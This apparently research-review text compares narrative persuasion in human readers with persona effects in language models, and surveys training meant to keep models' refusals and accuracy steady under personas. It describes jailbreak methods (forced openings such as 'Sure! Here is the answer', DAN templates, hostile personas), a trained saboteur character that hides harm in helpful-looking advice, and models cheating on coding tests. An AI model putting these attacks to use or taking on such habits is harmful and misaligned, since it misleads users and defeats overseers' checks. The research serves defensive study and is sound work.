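Green and Brock argued that an absorbing story leaves readers less able and less willing to object to what it says. They called this absorption "transportation", after the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns slightly changed. A transported reader's attention, imagery and feelings all focus on the events of the story. Facts that contradict the story become harder to recall, and the reader is reluctant to stop and check them. Green and Brock also proposed two ways stories could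 change beliefs without affecting readers' objections. A vivid story may affect people much as personal experience does, and readers may adopt the views of characters they have grown fond of.

In 2002, Slater and Rouner adapted the elaboration likelihood model, an established theory of how people weigh arguments, to cover stories. In the original theory, people examine arguments closely when they have the motivation and ability to do so. In the extended elaboration likelihood model, absorption in the plot and identification with the characters are what matter, because people can't easily dispute a story's message while following it closely. Personal relevance matters less for stories than for arguments, since people readily become absorbed in lives quite unlike their own.

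Identification means temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals, with less awareness of oneself. It often accompanies transportation, but a reader can be absorbed in a murder mystery without taking on any character's perspective.

Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) links different kinds of involvement to different kinds of resistance. Viewers absorbed in a plot may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, so they feel no pressure to resist. Viewers who feel close to a character may trust that character enough to accept views they would otherwise dispute.

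None of these theories implies that readers come to agree with every character. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) points out that absorbed readers may argue with a character who does harm while accepting the message of the story as a whole. A reader engrossed in a book about Voldemort would normally become more hostile to him.

### Four experiments on absorption

Green and Brock measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire, scored from 15 to 105, that included items on whether readers' minds had wandered and how vividly they had pictured the characters. In the first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They then answered questions about things the story only implied, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. The main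 analyses compared the more absorbed half of the readers with the less absorbed half.

In the first experiment, with 97 students, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought violence more likely than the other half did. Weaker evidence suggested that they also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients. But the researchers hadn't varied how absorbed the students were, so people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. To check this, the researchers asked another 50 students for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story. Those opinions didn't predict how absorbed the students became.

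The second experiment, with 69 students, also measured doubt. After answering the other questions, readers went back over the story and circled any "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half.

This is the study's best evidence that absorption reduces counterarguing, but it is indirect. Readers did the circling after they finished the story, so their marks may reflect their opinion of it more than any objections they had while reading. Green and Brock had also asked readers to list their thoughts, the usual way to detect counterarguing, but most wrote reactions such as "Horrifying", which neither supported nor disputed a belief. The sample was also too small to test whether people's beliefs changed because they had fewer doubts.

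The third experiment, with 274 students, gave clearer results. The more absorbed half were more likely to believe that violence is common, that the world is unjust and that crime doesn't pay. The two halves did not differ reliably in their views on psychiatric patients.

The researchers managed to change how absorbed people were only in the fourth experiment. The paper reports a sample of 258 students, although the group sizes add up to about 300. The students read "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on the ice. Neither harms the other, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, while others looked for words that would be too hard for a fourth-grader.

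The word search lowered the average absorption score from 63.8 to 59.0. It also lowered agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. People who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50, so the search removed more than half of the story's effect. This is much better evidence of cause than the earlier comparisons, but it isn't conclusive, because the students who did the search also remembered slightly less of the story. After one of two adjustments for this, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant.

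Labelling a story as fact or fiction had little effect on readers. The researchers presented "Murder at the Mall" as a newspaper report, a short story or, in the third experiment, a doctor's dream, and readers were about equally absorbed whichever label they saw. Many got the label wrong when asked later. In the fourth experiment, students had to confirm before they started whether the story was fact or fiction. All but 11 of 165 remembered correctly afterwards, but the label still didn't change their absorption or their beliefs.

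### Small average effects

Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled research on several kinds of resistance, including counterarguing and anger. In nine experiments, stories met with less resistance than other messages, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (d = −0.213, r = −0.107). If resistance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who got a story will be less resistant than a randomly chosen person who got another message about 56% of the time.

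Ratcliff and Sun also found, across 25 studies, that people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less. The correlation was r = −0.131, so differences in engagement accounted for less than 2% of the differences in resistance.

Absorption is more closely related to what people end up believing than to their resistance. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites an average correlation of 0.33 between absorption and belief, from the meta-analysis *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014). If absorption changed beliefs only by lowering resistance, its correlation with belief would be its correlation with resistance multiplied by the correlation between resistance and belief. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the result could be no larger than the correlation between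 absorption and resistance, about 0.13. Resistance is hard to measure, which may make its correlations look too small, but the gap still suggests that much of the effect comes about in some other way, perhaps through vivid imagery or attachment to the characters.

The overall effect of stories is also modest. In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) analysed 77 experiments with films, television and radio. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved people's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.236 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the range to about the 59th percentile. The average was 0.322 in laboratories and 0.112 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more natural settings. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of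 narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found somewhat larger effects, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 between exposure to a story and agreement with it.

It is less clear that stories persuade better than other messages with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference in 14 such comparisons, though their estimate was very imprecise. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. This advantage doesn't apply to a language model, which processes whatever is in its prompt.

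Oschatz and Marker examined how long stories keep their advantage over other messages, using 14 studies that compared the two both immediately and between one and 180 days later. The advantage was d = 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. Absorption explained only about 0.01 of the immediate advantage, and they found no sign that it explained the later one.

The effects of both kinds of message may have faded together, so those averages don't show that a story's effect stays the same. Rahmani and colleagues note that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both early and late. Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage of stories shrank by 0.002 a day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it would come to about 0.12, most of the advantage.

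### Stories that fail or backfire

The same story can have opposite effects on different groups. Xu and colleagues wrote a 671-word story about a couple struggling to find childcare and a 521-word message that argued for the same policies without characters. Among 1,747 American adults, the story produced less absorption and more counterarguing than the message. It also produced more counterarguing among 297 state legislators. In an online sample of 500 people, it produced more absorption and no increase in counterarguing.

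In the first of these samples, the story still increased support among people who had opposed the policies, so a story can persuade people without making them argue less. But it made the legislators less willing to promote the policies.

Fiction doesn't always change beliefs about its subject either. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) found that conspiracy-themed fiction did not make people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

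Green and Appel describe experiments by Krause and Rucker (2020) in which stories made people pay less attention to arguments. A story can help a weak argument, but a strong one may persuade better as plain facts. If the same were true of models, a long persona description would be most useful for getting a model to accept something it would reject on reflection.

Stories have less effect on people who are warned in advance that the message is meant to persuade them. According to Green and Appel, the warning works partly by reducing absorption and partly by making the story seem corny. But when Strange and Leung (1999) told some readers that a story about a student dropping out of high school did not describe a typical case, the story still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out.

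### Does more story do more?

Most researchers have measured how absorbed people became in a story of fixed length, and found that more absorbed readers agreed with the story more. These results don't show whether adding pages increases agreement. To show that dose effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to shorter and longer versions of the same story.

Green and Brock's scores for six stories suggest that length and absorption don't go together.

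| Story | Pages | Average absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Two Were Left" | 3 | 61 |
| "The Fisherman" | 8 | 61 |
| "Murder at the Mall" | 9 | 70–75 |
| "The Sniper" | 10 | 74 |
| "The Kidnapping" | 20 | 60 |
| "The Raven" | 20 | 59 |

The two longest stories absorbed readers no more than the shortest one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the stories also differed in plot and quality and had different readers. The two with the highest scores, "The Sniper" and "Murder at the Mall", came from an anthologised classic and a bestseller. But a strong effect of length would probably still have been visible.

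A story's content can change how absorbed readers are, even when its length stays the same. Green and Brock rewrote "Murder at the Mall" at the same length so that a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles and nobody dies. The absorption score was 62 for the new version and 74 for the original. Putting the parts of a story in random order also made it less absorbing in several studies that Green and Appel cite.

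Richer language may not make readers more absorbed in a story. In an experiment by Koopman (2016), people read a chapter of a literary novel either as published or with its metaphors and other stylistic devices removed. Readers found the original more striking but were no more absorbed in it.

Ratcliff and Sun report that a story's length, along with its genre, medium and kind of character, changed how closely engagement and resistance were related. That relationship could be stronger or weaker in long stories even if long and short stories met with the same resistance on average.

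In *Measuring the Effects of Narrative and Analytical Messages in Video Production*, Randolph, Telg and colleagues (2021) made short, medium and long videos about food safety on farms, some built around personal stories and others around facts. All the videos led to positive attitudes, and the researchers call for more work on length. These results don't establish that longer stories persuade people more.

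Absorption is easier to lower than to raise. Readers who had to count numbers at the bottom of the screen were less absorbed than those who could ignore them. Green and Appel conclude that instructions about how to read can reduce absorption but have not raised it above its ordinary level. Reading positive reviews beforehand has raised it, and so has practice in forming vivid mental images. None of these methods adds text to the story, so even if absorption weakens people's resistance, a writer can't count on extra detail to produce it.

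### Being told to become someone

In some ways, the closest human equivalent of a persona prompt is an instruction that Green and Brock gave in their second and third experiments. They asked some readers to immerse themselves in "Murder at the Mall" as an actor would in a role. In the second experiment, the instructions ended with "You are now Joan Mason!", the name of Katie's older sister. When asked how far they had tried to become Joan, these readers averaged 50 on a 60-point scale, compared with 36 for readers given ordinary instructions. Yet they were not reliably more absorbed, and their beliefs were no closer to those the story implied.

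This resembles the most common result in Personascope, where models took on a character's identity without much change in their values. But Joan is a grieving sister, not a villain, and the experiment didn't measure whether readers took on her values in particular. Unlike a model with a persona, the readers also never had to speak as the character. An experiment with actors who spend hours improvising in character would be a better comparison than any reading experiment.

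Readers and models also differ in what they take from a text. Green and Appel report that readers are most likely to adopt a story's general claims and least likely to adopt details that belong to its setting. Someone watching a political drama may form a view on a political issue but is unlikely to think the fictional president is the real one. Models in Personascope mostly did the reverse, adopting the character's personal details while their moral answers changed little.

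### Comparing the size and shape of the effects

Studies of personas in models and studies of stories in people measure different things. Researchers ask readers what they themselves believe after the story is over, but they question a model while the persona text is still in its context, and its answers may be the character's. Fifteen facts were enough to make Llama answer identity questions as Hitler, while the average story changes people's views only slightly, but this contrast doesn't show that models are easier to persuade. A person who had read a biography of Hitler could also name his parents and birthplace if asked to answer as him, without having been persuaded of anything.

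We also can't compare the shapes of the effects. The S-shaped curve for models came from tests at many prompt lengths, but most experiments on stories compare only two groups, and two points can't distinguish a curve from a straight line. If people also change suddenly after enough pages, these experiments would not have shown it.

### Knowing that it is fiction

Models resemble readers more closely in how they respond to knowing that something is fiction. Readers who knew that a story was invented were influenced about as much as those who thought it was true. Models often seem to recognise that they are playing a part, but this doesn't stop them from giving harmful advice in character.

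Readers and models could still behave alike for different reasons. According to transportation theory, stories affect readers because they temporarily lose touch with what they know about the real world. A model may simply be answering as the character because someone asked it to. Another difference is that readers of "Murder at the Mall" gave their own opinions about violence, whereas a model speaking as Voldemort may be reporting Voldemort's.

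### What remains afterwards

Readers remember a story after they finish it. Some keep thinking about the characters or imagining other endings. Green and Appel describe research suggesting that memories that seem to confirm a story help it change beliefs. A model whose persona is only in its prompt has no equivalent, because nothing carries over to a new conversation.

When the assistant called Paul kept its identity without its description, the conversation still contained details about him, so the model was drawing on that text rather than on memory.

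Fine-tuning is a better match for lasting persuasion because it changes the model's weights, so its effects persist without a reminder. But it is a much more intensive intervention than a story. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same set of facts about Hitler up to five times, whereas Oschatz and Marker included only studies in which people received a single message once.

### Whether a model has objections to suppress

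The theories about readers assume that people have objections, which a story leaves them too busy or too unwilling to raise. A model's trained default may not work this way. A person counterargues by thinking of reasons against a message, but a model can refuse a request without first composing any, because training has made a refusal the most likely reply.

The word "attention" makes readers and models seem more alike than they are. A person's attention is limited, so a reader absorbed in a story has less left for arguing with it. In a model, a long persona description can take attention from other text in the prompt, such as a safety instruction. But the trained default is in the model's weights, so a longer description can't take attention from it in the same way.

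The reasoning that some models write out before answering is the closest thing to observable counterarguing. If persona text affected models the way an absorbing story is supposed to affect people, this reasoning should contain no objections when the model adopts the persona's behavior. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Afonin and colleagues examined the reasoning behind misaligned answers and found that about two-thirds of it mentioned harm, danger or recklessness.

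That evidence comes from prompts containing false or reckless answers, not a life story. The researchers also selected reasoning that had led to bad answers, so we can't tell from the figure whether objections were more common when the model behaved well. And a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what determines its answer. Still, a theory of suppressed objections doesn't easily explain cases in which the objections appear in the written reasoning.

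### Predictions for models

If models resembled absorbed readers, several things should follow. Few of them have had a direct test.

| Prediction | Evidence from models |
|---|---|
| A life story has more effect than the same sentences in random order. | No direct test with personas. In *ContextEcho*, shuffled parts of a coding session changed the Assistant's manner about as much as the original session. |
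| Adding length without new facts has little effect. | Ten personas kept almost the same scores after gaining 1,200 tokens or more, but the scores measured likeness to human answers. |
| A warning beforehand weakens the effect. | An instruction to put safety first nearly cancelled the effect of 16 false answers on Gemini 3 Pro. No test with long persona descriptions. |
| Describing the persona as a role makes little difference. | GPT-4.1's value drift as Voldemort was 0.56 with a prompt that told it to "roleplay" and 0.64 with the main two-sentence prompt. |
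| A competing task weakens the persona. | Characters faded sooner in dialogues about tasks than in interviews, but the topics differed too. |
| A first-person life story produces a stronger identity than a third-person one. | No direct test. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 16 health studies that found more identification with first-person stories. |
| Objections become rarer in the model's reasoning as the persona text gets longer. | No direct test. |

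Several of these predictions would hold even if models had nothing like absorption. For instance, the safety instruction is only loosely similar to a forewarning, which alerts people that someone wants to change their minds. The instruction specifies which of two rules to follow, so any model trained to obey instructions should respond to it. A competing task could likewise weaken a persona by filling the context with replies in the Assistant's ordinary voice.

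The prediction about random order is more useful because it separates absorption from the main rival explanation. In the belief formula, consistent examples add up as evidence about who is speaking, so rearranging them should make little difference. But readers become less absorbed when a story is out of order. Suppose each sentence on a page about the captain makes sense alone. If shuffling the sentences greatly reduced his effect on the model's advice, the narrative would account for part of that effect. If the shuffled page had the same effect, the model would probably be using his biography as a collection of facts.

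## Training defaults to hold under any persona

Developers can try to train a model's defaults firmly enough that persona text doesn't override them. They may want the default character to persist, so that a model told to be a ship's captain keeps answering as the Assistant. Or they may want only certain behaviours to persist in every persona, so that the model talks like the captain but still refuses to help poison someone.

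Training a model so that no persona can displace its default character would also protect its refusals, but it would make the model useless to a novelist, or to a company that wants its support assistant to have its own name and manner. Training only the chosen behaviours to hold avoids this problem, if training can separate them from the rest of how the model plays a persona. Both approaches change the weights, whereas activation capping has to be applied whenever the model runs.

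### Giving a model a new default character

Large AI companies train characters into their assistants but don't publish the full method. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version and used it to train 11 characters into each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some characters differ mainly in manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Others differ in values, and these include a loving assistant, one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur who hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

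Training starts with a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous character is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation then makes the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own. Finally, the small model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which both speakers are the same character. Fine-tuning on this text is meant to fill in details that the constitution left out.

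To test whether the characters would last, the researchers took 500 ordinary prompts and added instructions to drop any act, such as ignoring role-play and responding in a way true to the model's "real identity". A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written each answer. When the character came only from a system prompt, the model often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the characters much better than system prompts in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Averaged across the models, the trained characters were the easiest to recognise.

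This result is good evidence that training changed the models' default, but it shows less robustness than it seems to. The instructions told models to stop acting, not to adopt a different persona. A model with a sarcastic system prompt that drops the sarcasm when a user asks for its real identity has done what the user asked, while a model trained to be sarcastic has no other default to return to. The result doesn't show whether a model trained to be loving would stay loving if it were given a two-page description of a cruel captain to play.

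Another test more closely resembled the way context builds up in a conversation. The original model wrote the first answer in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. For models trained without the self-written text, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The text therefore made the new default harder to displace, at least by one earlier reply, which is far less context than the hundred rounds over which Lestat faded.

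A judge model also rated the trained characters more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained characters beat prompted ones about 90% of the time in Llama and Qwen, but only 56.5% of the time in Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also supplied the answers that the characters learned from, so it may have favoured its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model-based judges may introduce bias and circularity.

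Another test measured preferences without asking the models to describe themselves. Each model had to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which, and a judge inferred the choice from its answer. Before training, the rankings of about 150 traits for three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.44. After training with the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, so the models ended up with much the same default.

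The effect on general ability was small on average but uneven. In Qwen, the loving and flourishing characters lost about seven points on TruthfulQA and gained more than ten on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. The saboteur did worst. In Llama, its MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because its constitution encourages subtly misleading answers. The method works for bad characters as well as good ones, so it can also make harmful defaults hard to displace.

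### Training a safe role

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a character specifically to make models safer. Ordinary safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and a model may learn little more from this than to open with a refusal. An attacker who can write the first words of the answer, such as "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:", often gets the model to write the rest.

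Supervised safe-role fine-tuning (SSRFT) trains small models on answers given in the character of an honest, kind and upright fictional person. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, wrote the person's profile and answered about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires in character. It also turned the questions into everyday situations, so that a statement about making friends easily became a question about a neighbour's invitation. The researchers added 240 refusals in the same character, then trained the small models on the answers without showing them the profile. For comparison, they trained other copies on a similar amount of text, made up of ordinary conversation and plain refusals of the same 240 requests.

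The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got harmful answers when the researchers forced the opening words.

| Model | Before training | Plain refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 59.6 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma2-2B, base | 75.9 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, base | 70.4 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| LRC-4B, base | 24.7 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
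| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The safe role helped all four base models a good deal, but it made one of the two instruction-tuned models worse and barely changed the other. This is a serious limitation, because nearly everyone uses models that already have a default character. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role competes with that default. One sign of this is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct became less consistent on a personality questionnaire. The entropy of its answers, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option, rose from 0.20 to 0.91.

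The study's closest equivalent to a rival persona was a set of jailbreak templates named after DAN. On these, Llama gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time with the safe role and 30.1% with plain refusals. The rates for LRC-4B were 48.4% and 59.7%, and the safe role made no real difference in Qwen2.5-3B. A model with a kind and upright default can still often give harmful answers.

The researchers also compared training the role with putting its profile in LRC-4B's system prompt. Without a forced opening, harmful answers fell from 37.2% to 33.0% with the prompt and to 18.8% with training. The training also included 240 refusals, and training on plain refusals alone lowered the rate to 22.2%, so the refusals may account for most of the gap between prompting and training. The role itself made more difference under a forced opening, where the rate of harmful answers was 12.7% with plain refusals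 and 5.0% with the safe role.

Training the role also led to fewer needless refusals than training on plain refusals. After this training, Llama fully answered 54.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 30.0% after training on plain refusals. It still did not fully answer the other 46.0%.

### Teaching Beam that it is an AI

Reflection's identity training for Beam more narrowly reinforces the model's default description of itself as a helpful AI assistant trained by Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company began with a few handwritten and synthetic examples, about 0.5% of the total in that stage of fine-tuning. Half used Beam's own system prompt and half used a generic one. The company then used reinforcement learning on realistic questions about the model's identity and adversarial attempts to change it. A judge model scored the answers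 because a search for the right name would incorrectly score a sentence like "I am not ChatGPT".

The report's general account of reinforcement learning helps to explain why the examples came first. If a share π of the model's sampled answers show some behaviour, the log odds of that behaviour change at a rate proportional to:

g · π · (1 − π)

Here *g* is how much better those answers score than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. The value of π(1 − π) is 0.0099 for a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers and 0.25 for one that appears in half of them, so the more common behaviour grows about 25 times as fast. When a behaviour is very rare, reinforcement learning has almost no instances of it to reinforce, but a small set of examples can fix that.

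By the same formula, a behaviour that appears in nearly every answer also stops getting stronger. Once a model always gives its name correctly when asked politely, training on more polite questions doesn't change it much. The identity therefore probably becomes harder to displace because of the adversarial questions.

The judge rewards the model based on what it says it is, so even perfect scores would show only that the model resists adopting another identity. They would be weak evidence about value drift, because a model could say it is Beam while recommending that a captain flog his crew.

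### How far trained behaviour spreads

Developers do this training in some contexts and hope its effects will carry over to others, but sometimes the effects carry over where nobody wants them. OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this episode to introduce their proposal that the default persona keeps influencing the model under every other persona. If so, training that changes the default should spread widely, while training that changes only a local persona should stay within that persona.

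One small experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered the rate only to 26.2%, although the original model refused everything under the same prompt. A prompt telling the original model to accept harmful requests raised its rate to 76.1%. Trained defaults can therefore persist under contrary instructions, but the original model's refusal default held only about one time in four, and the harmful default held about as often against an instruction meant to correct it.

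In the main experiment, the researchers trained two small models on four habits: mentioning goblins, flattering users, cheating on coding tests and reasoning briefly. They trained each habit separately under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They then measured each habit's narrowness, which is its strength under the training prompt minus its average strength under other prompts. A habit that appears in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under others has a narrowness of 50 points.

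Before any of this training, they had measured how far the activations under each prompt were from those under the default. The further the training prompt was from the default, the less the habit spread to other prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under every prompt, while one learned under a more unusual character tended to stay with that character.

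The researchers also deliberately reduced the distance between a persona and the model's default behavior. Using ordinary web text, they trained the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the habit spread completely. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Some of the drop for flattery probably came from the additional training itself, because making two unrelated personas more alike also lowered narrowness, to 16.9.

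This suggests teaching a refusal in or near the default context if it has to hold under many personas. A model that was taught the refusal only while playing a ship's captain may not refuse when it plays a pirate.

A developer can also protect the default while training something else. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a checker that the model could fool. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to cheat in 42% to 55% of answers, including 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. When the researchers added a penalty for any change in how the model responded with no system prompt, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four test prompts, and accuracy stayed about as high as with ordinary training.

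All the contexts in this study were fixed system prompts, which leaves open whether the same pattern holds when a persona comes from a document or builds up over a conversation. The study also measured how far the *training* persona was from the default. That doesn't show how different a captain has to be from the Assistant, or how fully he has to be described, before a habit trained by default stops showing.

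### The same refusal with and without the captain

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, aim for fixed behaviour instead of a fixed character. They want the probability of a safe answer to a harmful request *q* to be about the same under any persona *p* as with no persona:

π(safe | p, q) ≈ π(safe | q)

Their method, Persona-Invariant Alignment, trains for this with a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different answers to the same request. The model processes each harmful request twice, once with a persona in the prompt and once without, and each version yields a probability distribution over possible answers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

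loss = average of D(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q))

Training holds the model's distribution without a persona fixed. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time by default but 30% of the time as the captain. If training could change both rates, it might bring them together at 60%, making the model consistent but much less safe. Because the default is fixed, training can reduce the penalty only by making the captain refuse more often. If we treat the answer as a choice between refusing and complying, the penalty is 1.14 when the captain refuses 30% of the time, 0.07 at 90% and zero at 99%.

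With the distributions in this order, the penalty is heavy when the persona makes an answer the model often gives by default very unlikely. Li and colleagues chose this order so that the model would keep its whole range of safe answers instead of settling on one stock refusal.

They combined this loss with examples of safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests, many of them given under one of 100 hostile personas, and with ordinary helpful answers. They then tested two models with new personas designed to defeat refusals.

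| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under hostile personas | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| Average on general ability tests | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Consistency in playing characters | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.63 |

This is a large gain in safety with modest drawbacks. Most of Qwen's loss in ability came from one set of science questions, where two simpler kinds of training caused about the same drop. The rest came from slightly lower scores for following instructions. The increase in needless refusals is a clearer drawback, since one model now refuses about one harmless request in eleven and the other about one in six.

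Most of the improvement came from training on good and bad answers to hostile personas, which a developer could do without any new theory. Without the consistency loss, this training alone reduced harmful answers to 9.9% in Qwen and 7.2% in Llama. The loss therefore accounts for 4.5 points of Qwen's 54.7-point improvement and 2 of Llama's 25. The paper calls the loss essential, which seems too strong, although it did remove nearly half of the failures that remained in Qwen.

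It's also unclear whether the captain still sounds like a captain when he refuses. The loss compares whole answers, so it pulls the wording towards the default along with the decision. The scores for playing characters come from harmless role-play, so they don't measure this. A developer who wanted an in-character refusal would need a penalty on the decision alone, or examples of captains refusing a poisoning request in their own words.

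### Right answers and convincing characters

Developers may also want a model's accuracy to stay the same under any persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measures this stability by dividing the model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. For example, a model that scores 40% as a kindergartener and 50% as a mathematician has a stability of 0.8. The 16 test personas included a physics professor, a carpenter, and someone described as "dumb and lazy".

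The first tests used published models. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B had a stability of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-32B had been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, and the Llama models hadn't. But Qwen3-32B was less convincing as a kindergartener than Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated Llama as sounding more like one in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%, and the rest were ties.

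Those models differ in many ways besides one stage of training, so the researchers also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in different ways on the same school math problems. The accuracy and stability figures are for MATH500, and the role-play score measures how well the model kept to its assigned identity.

| Further training | Average accuracy | Accuracy with worst persona | Stability | Role-play |
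|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed personas | 47.1% | 41.0% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model somewhat more stable but slightly worse at keeping its identity. The trade-off in these figures is small and doesn't appear everywhere. Stability barely rose on the school problems, from 0.956 to 0.959, and fell on easy programming problems, from 0.741 to 0.721. The average of all five role-play measures in the same test rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79.

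Stability should be read alongside performance, because a model that failed equally under every persona would have a perfect stability score. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised stability more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but mostly by making the model worse under its good personas.

Reinforcement learning should make a model's accuracy more stable across personas. If training reaches its ideal result with a persona in the prompt, it raises the log odds of a correct answer by 1/β under every persona, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If 1/β is 2 and the model starts out answering correctly 80% of the time as a professor and 40% as a kindergartener, training raises those rates to 97% and 83%. Stability, the lower rate divided by the higher, rises from 0.50 to 0.86. The kindergartener gains more percentage points because the professor had less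 room to improve.

The guarantee applies only if the model trains with personas. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model only the problems, so the model gets no direct practice in solving them as a kindergartener. PerMix-RLVR adds that practice by putting a persona in the system prompt for each problem, drawn at random from a set of 25. The set includes a statistician, a Zen master and Harry Potter, and none of its personas appear in the test. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

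Training with personas in the prompt raised accuracy under the worst persona to 41.0%, compared with 34.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The role-play score was also higher, at 3.41 compared with 3.06, and exceeded the score before any training. This is a little surprising, because the reward was for correct arithmetic. Oh and colleagues argue that training reinforces whichever styles lead to right answers. With personas in the prompt, the model can learn to be both in character and correct, so training is less likely to push it out of character. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

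The method did not help on the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 5.8% and the mixed version 3.8%, with no gain in stability. According to the paper, stability means little when a model gets nearly everything wrong.

### What a persona should be free to change

Training a model to perform the same under any persona can make it play some personas less realistically, as one of the paper's examples shows. Llama, playing a kindergartener, was asked to find the distance between two points on a graph. Before any further training, it replied, "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10." A program that checks answers would give this no credit, but a kindergartener might say it. Whether training should remove such replies depends on why someone wanted the kindergartener persona.

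Fiction, simulation and branded assistants are all legitimate uses of personas, but they have different requirements. The table gives one reasonable division, using the four outcomes that researchers measure.

| Use | Identity | Values | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's support assistant | New name and manner | Stay fixed | Stay fixed | Stays fixed |
| A villain in a novel | Changes | Change within the story | Fixed for real help with harm | Follows what the villain knows |
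| A simulated pupil or survey respondent | Changes | Change | Fixed for real help with harm | Matches the person's |

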